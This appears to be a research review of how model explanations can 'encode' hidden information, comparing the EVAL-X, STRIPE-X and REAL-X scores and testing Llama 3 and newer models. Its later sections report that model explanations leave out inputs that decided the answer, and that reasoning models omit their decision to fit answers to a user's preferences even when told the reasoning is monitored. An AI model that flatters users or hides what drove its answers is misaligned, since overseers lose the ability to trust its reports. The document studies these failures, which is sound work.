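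If an encoding explainer predicts well, its score falls below the floor only when the penalty is large enough. Its EVAL-X score is at most −H(y | x), the score of the full record. This maximum is above the floor by I(y; x), the information that the full record gives about the label. A penalty larger than I(y; x) is therefore always enough, so any α above I(y; x) divided by the explainer's ENCODE-METER will work. In the coin example, this threshold is 0.368 / 0.102, or about 3.6, but the encoding explainer's EVAL-X score is below the maximum, so any α above about 2.5 is enough.

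### One alpha for all explainers?

Puli and colleagues call STRIPE-X a strong detector on the basis of this argument, but strong detection, as they define it, needs a single α that works for every pair of one encoding and one non-encoding explainer. They prove only that for each such pair, some α ranks the two correctly. In the proof, the α needed grows without limit as the encoding explainer's ENCODE-METER approaches zero.

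A variation on the coin example, which is not in the paper, shows the difference. It adds a fourth input, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to everything else. When the number is below 0.1, the explainer shows only the relevant bit. Otherwise it also shows c. This explainer encodes on a tenth of all records, but its ENCODE-METER is only about 0.0006 nats. At α = 20 it scores −0.35, far above the floor and above the score of the non-encoding explainer that always shows a. α would have to be nearly 600 to push its score below the floor. If it encoded on one record in a hundred, α would have to exceed 60,000.

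The ENCODE-METER shrinks roughly with the square of the share of records affected, because the encoding explanations have little weight in the average and the mutual information for each of them is small when the explainer rarely makes that selection. At α = 20, the explainer in this example could encode on more than 45% of records and still stay above the floor. With a continuous input, as here, no single α ranks all explainers correctly. If the data allow only a finite number of different records, there are finitely many explainers, and some very large α will rank them all correctly.

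So a score below the floor shows encoding, but an explainer that scores above the floor may still encode. This may matter less than it sounds, because the explainer that encodes on a tenth of records gives the full reason for the other nine tenths. Many users would sensibly prefer it to one that always shows a.

### Estimating the score

The true probabilities are unknown in practice, so the ENCODE-METER has to be estimated, and raising α magnifies any error in proportion. With α = 20, overestimating the ENCODE-METER by 0.018 nats would push even the best explainer in the coin example below the floor. With α = 600, an overestimate of 0.0006 nats would be enough. Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it placed the explainers they knew to be encoding below those they knew were not encoding.

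STRIPE-X needs two trained models. The first is the EVAL-X model, trained on random subsets of the inputs. A generative model that fills in the hidden inputs can replace it, and researchers can choose whichever predicts held-out data better.

The second model estimates the ENCODE-METER by measuring how much the label reveals about the selection. Because mutual information is symmetric, this equals how much the selection reveals about the label. In the coin example, a reader who sees a = 1 would give a 50% chance that the explainer selected a. Learning that y = 1 raises this to 64%, and learning that y = 0 lowers it to 17%. Puli and colleagues train this model, a classifier, to predict the selection from the shown values and an extra slot that holds either the label or a blank. The estimate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's predictions with and without the label,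 averaged over explanations and over labels drawn from the EVAL-X model.

Because a divergence can't be negative, neither can this estimate. For a non-encoding explainer, whose true value is zero, errors can therefore only lower the STRIPE-X score, so a score slightly below the floor is weak evidence of encoding. Each explainer also needs a newly trained classifier. Puli and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this training. They use a generative model to generate complete records that fit the shown values and a given label, then run the explainer on those records to see how often it makes the same selection. This requires a good generative model and unrestricted access to the explainer.

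Errors in the first model can be worse. In an example from the paper, y is 1 exactly when two fair coins differ, and two other inputs are pure noise. Suppose the EVAL-X model wrongly assigns probability 1 to y = 1 when given only the first noise input, and probability 1 to y = 0 when given only the second. An explainer can then compute y from the coins and show the first noise input when y is 1 and the second when y is 0. Its EVAL-X score is 0, the highest possible, but would be −0.69 under a correct model. Hsia and colleagues' search for words that shift the evaluator's predictions exploits the same kind of error.

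Puli and colleagues use this example only against EVAL-X, and the penalty would catch it if the second model were accurate. The selection reveals y completely, so the ENCODE-METER is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The estimate is the same even with labels drawn from the faulty EVAL-X model, and at α = 20 the STRIPE-X score is about −13.9. An explainer would have to exploit errors in both models to escape the penalty, which is harder but still possible.

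## Do explanation methods and language models encode in practice?

Puli and colleagues first tested the scores on explainers they had built to encode. In one simulation, they added two irrelevant bits to the coin example. In the other, they replaced every input except the control-flow bit with a normally distributed number. The results of both matched the theory. ROAR gave the marginal explainer the same score as one that shows every input, and EVAL-X scored the marginal explainer above the non-encoding explainer that always shows the first input. STRIPE-X scored the position-based, prediction-based and marginal explainers below the floor of −0.69.

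### Dogs and cats

Puli and colleagues then repeated the test with photographs, using the task in which a colour determines whether the top or bottom animal gives the label. An explainer can show any of four patches, two of colour and two of animals. They trained their networks on 8,000 of these images and computed the scores on 10,000 others.

The position-based explainer shows the upper colour patch if the whole image suggests "dog" and the lower one otherwise. The prediction-based explainer shows whichever patch gives the prediction closest to the whole image's. The marginal explainer shows only the relevant animal. The table reports ROAR as the retrained model's average error (log loss), so higher is better in every column.

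| Explainer | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X (α = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR scores two of the three encoding explainers as high as the best explainer. EVAL-X scores those two below the best explainer but well above the explainer that always shows the bottom animal. Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explainers below both non-encoding explainers.

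The marginal explainer, however, scores only 0.18 below the floor, and whether it falls below the floor at all depends on the choice of α. The gap between its EVAL-X and STRIPE-X scores is 0.46, which implies an estimated ENCODE-METER of 0.023 nats. With α = 10, it would score about −0.64, which is above the floor, and it would pass. It fails only if α exceeds about 12.

Part of the problem is probably that the ENCODE-METER estimate for the images is too low. The coin example has the same structure as the images and similar EVAL-X scores, but its exact ENCODE-METER is 0.102 nats, more than four times the estimate for the images. The network that estimates the ENCODE-METER may have learned only part of the relationship between the label and the selection. Underestimating the ENCODE-METER favors an encoding explainer because it reduces the penalty.

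### REAL-X

Puli and colleagues knew in advance which of these explainers encoded. REAL-X is a harder test because Jethani and colleagues designed it in 2021 to prevent encoding. Its predictor learns only from random subsets of the inputs, as the EVAL-X model does. The selector learns to choose inputs that let this predictor give the true label a high probability, with a penalty λ for each input chosen. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, it can't learn a code from them. Training the predictor before the selector or alongside it gives similar results.

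To check that any improvement came from this separation, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation technique as REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly. On the handwritten digits, REAL-X's selections gave 86.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, compared with 56.9% for BASE-X. BASE-X encoded some digits, such as 1 and 7, by showing a few pixels or none.

They also used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The predictors of the jointly trained methods (L2X, INVASE and BASE-X) were right at least 73% of the time, but accuracy under EVAL-X was only 52% to 54%, little better than guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose the condition. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The radiologists saw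 the selections in random order, which strengthens the test. But the methods didn't have to show equal amounts of each image, so REAL-X may have ranked higher partly because it showed more.

The EVAL-X results are less independent than the radiologists' rankings, because REAL-X is trained to do well on almost the same measure. REAL-X also has the weakness that the coin example showed in EVAL-X, where the best-scoring one-input explanation is an encoding one.

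Puli and colleagues confirmed this by limiting REAL-X to one input in the simulations and one patch in the images. Its selections matched the marginal encoding explainer's on at least 80% of the simulated records and on every image. In both cases its STRIPE-X score was below the floor. For the simulations, they found the best selection by exact search instead of training a selector, so poor training can't explain those results. Ties between the two relevant bits probably explain why the match was incomplete in the version with bits.

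Separate training stops the predictor from learning a code, but the selector can still use a control-flow input to decide what to show without showing that input. Ellinson and colleagues found in 2026 that REAL-X always identified such an input, which they call the switch feature, but they did not cap the number of inputs it could show. REAL-X could therefore show the switch feature together with the inputs it pointed to, and doing so improved the prediction by more than the added penalty.

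A high enough penalty has the same effect as a cap. In the coin example, showing c as well as the relevant bit raises the average log-probability by about 0.12 nats. The REAL-X objective is therefore best served by two inputs if λ is below 0.12, and the result does not encode. If λ is between about 0.12 and 0.25, one bit is best and the result encodes. Above that, the best choice is to show nothing. (These thresholds are new calculations, not figures from either paper.)

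The choice of λ therefore matters. On synthetic data, Jethani and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest accuracy. On the digits and X-rays, they chose the setting that showed the fewest inputs while keeping accuracy within 5% of the full model's. This rule favours short explanations, so it may also favour encoding. The EVAL-X results can't rule out encoding, because only the best possible score guarantees that an explainer does not encode, and REAL-X's 86.7% on the digits is well below the full model's 97.8%.

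REAL-X also did less well on harder data. It still identified the switch feature in 97% to 99% of cases when Ellinson and colleagues gave the inputs correlations of 0.7 or more, but it recovered only 48% to 79% of the relevant inputs on their credit-card records.

### Other attribution methods

Methods that don't train a selector can also encode. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) applied standard attribution methods to small datasets built from logical rules, where the information in any set of inputs is known exactly. It masked the inputs that a method rated unimportant, then retrained a model on the rest. The retrained model was much more accurate than the remaining values should have allowed, so the masks must have carried information. Several methods, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and Kernel SHAP, rarely encoded on the simple datasets, but on more complex rules the masks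 encoded consistently. These are toy problems, but the results suggest that encoding depends on how the inputs interact as well as on the method.

Some people also explain predictions with attention maps, which are the weights that models such as transformers use to combine their inputs. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which a control-flow input determines whether the first or the second input sets the label's probability. A small attention model predicts as well as possible, but its highest attention weight falls on whichever of those two inputs sets the probability, never on the control-flow input.

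The explanation in their example does not encode by the paper's own definition, because the value of the relevant input reveals the control-flow input. In the example's data, the first input is 1 or 2 when it is relevant and 0 when it is not, and the second input follows a similar pattern. The example is easy to fix by making the first two inputs independent of the control-flow input and adding a constant input, like the marker that opens a text in many language models. The model can then direct the constant's attention to the first or second input depending on the control-flow input, and the resulting map encodes. This shows that an attention map can encode, but the construction involves no trained model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

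### Llama 3

Puli and colleagues also tested explanations from Meta's language model Llama 3. They generated 10,000 film reviews from a template. Each review describes the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, then ends with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending is a control-flow input because it determines which adjective describes the film. The researchers asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and for the words in the review that explained its answer.

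In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the film was "hollow". When the review ended with "that is it", Llama 3's explanation was only "hollow". When the ending reversed the adjectives, the explanation was only "resplendent". Llama 3 had evidently used the ending to choose the adjective, but the explanation left the ending out. This is marginal encoding, and it occurred in more than 70% of the data, where the explanation included the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was. Someone who reads only the explanations would conclude that a single adjective determines the sentiment.

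The scores agree, as the explanations had an EVAL-X score of −0.497 and an estimated ENCODE-METER of 0.114 nats, which gives a STRIPE-X score of −2.78 at α = 20. Unlike the marginal explainer's result on images, this result hardly depends on α, because any value above about 1.7 would put the score below the floor.

The scores cover only the 8,136 reviews with the five most common selections. This does not undermine the main finding, because more than half of the 10,000 explanations would still have omitted the deciding sentence even if all the excluded ones had been complete. The paper does not specify whether the labels were the sentiments built into the template or Llama 3's own answers, but this matters only where Llama 3 got the sentiment wrong.

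The prompt is a bigger problem because it asked Llama 3 to explain its answer with "as few words as possible" and also to include every word it had looked at. These instructions conflict, and following the first could lead a model to leave out the ending. However, the prompt also contained two worked examples that described how the second sentence determines the relevant adjective, so Llama 3 had been told that this sentence mattered. Puli and colleagues conclude that the model encodes despite being instructed not to. A more cautious reading is that it encodes when asked for a short explanation, as REAL-X does. Testing the prompt without the request for brevity would have helped show which reading is right.

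The experiment also covers only one model, from 2024, and uses a template in which one sentence serves only to determine which adjective counts. Ordinary reviews rarely have this structure. The result shows that a language model's explanations can encode, but it is little evidence of how often they do so in normal use.

### Newer language models

Later studies have tested many more models for a slightly different problem, where an explanation leaves out an input that affected the answer. This can happen without encoding.

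Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the answer changed, and if so, whether the model's explanation mentioned the word. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B was asked whether a text about a man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. The text also mentioned someone entering a building, and changing "building" to "greyish building" raised the model's probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 93.8%. Its explanation was only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

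Larger models did better on every measure in the study, which suggests that Llama 3's failure may be less common in stronger models. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could pass the simplest version of this test by repeating the whole question in its explanation. They therefore check whether explanations are more likely to mention words that changed the answer than words that did not, and compare prompts asking for concise explanations with prompts asking for comprehensive ones. The Llama 3 experiment lacks that comparison.

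Some newer tests would miss the kind of encoding found in Llama 3. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly has a model list the words that mattered to its answer. The test removes those words and checks whether the answer changes. Removing "hollow" from the film review would probably change the answer, so the explanation would pass without mentioning the ending. ROAR would miss the encoding for the same reason. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) instead asks models to edit a text so that their own answer changes. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. But a model could succeed on the film review by replacing "hollow" with "wonderful", without revealing that the ending mattered.

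Tests of what an explanation implies about *other* inputs are better suited to the problem. Someone told only that "hollow" mattered would wrongly expect the same answer if the ending changed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how well other models could predict a model's answers to altered questions, with and without its explanation of the original answer. Explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide, but most of the wrong predictions remained wrong, and the benefit did not rise steadily with model size.

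The most recent evidence on omission concerns the reasoning that models write before they answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. They gave each model a question with two sides, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with information about the user's preference. This information was in either the user's message or a tool result, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails. They then counted how often, when an answer took the user's side, the reasoning included a decision to fit the answer to the preference.

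All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the preference came through a tool or when they had to infer it. The gap in recording rates between preferences stated in the user's message and those that came through a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

These figures probably overstate how often the reasoning omits the preference altogether, because a model that mentioned the preference without stating an intention to act on it counted as a failure. Some answers may also have matched the preference by chance, since each question had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by including only cases where the model took no firm side without the information. Neither problem obviously explains why the failures depended so consistently on where the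 information came from. Evidently, current models' reasoning can still omit something that influenced the answer.

None of these studies estimates an ENCODE-METER. It is unclear how to estimate one for free text, because a written explanation does not divide into a selection of features and the values of those features. Puli and colleagues say that free-text explanations can also encode, and that extending their tests to free text is an important next step.

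They also give a reason for wanting free-text explanations. Suppose a model answers "Eileen Gu" when asked who won an X Games skiing event three years after her debut in 2021. An explanation that highlights "3 years after her debut in 2021" marks the right words but does not show the calculation. A sentence saying that the year is 2024, and that Gu won then, would be more useful.
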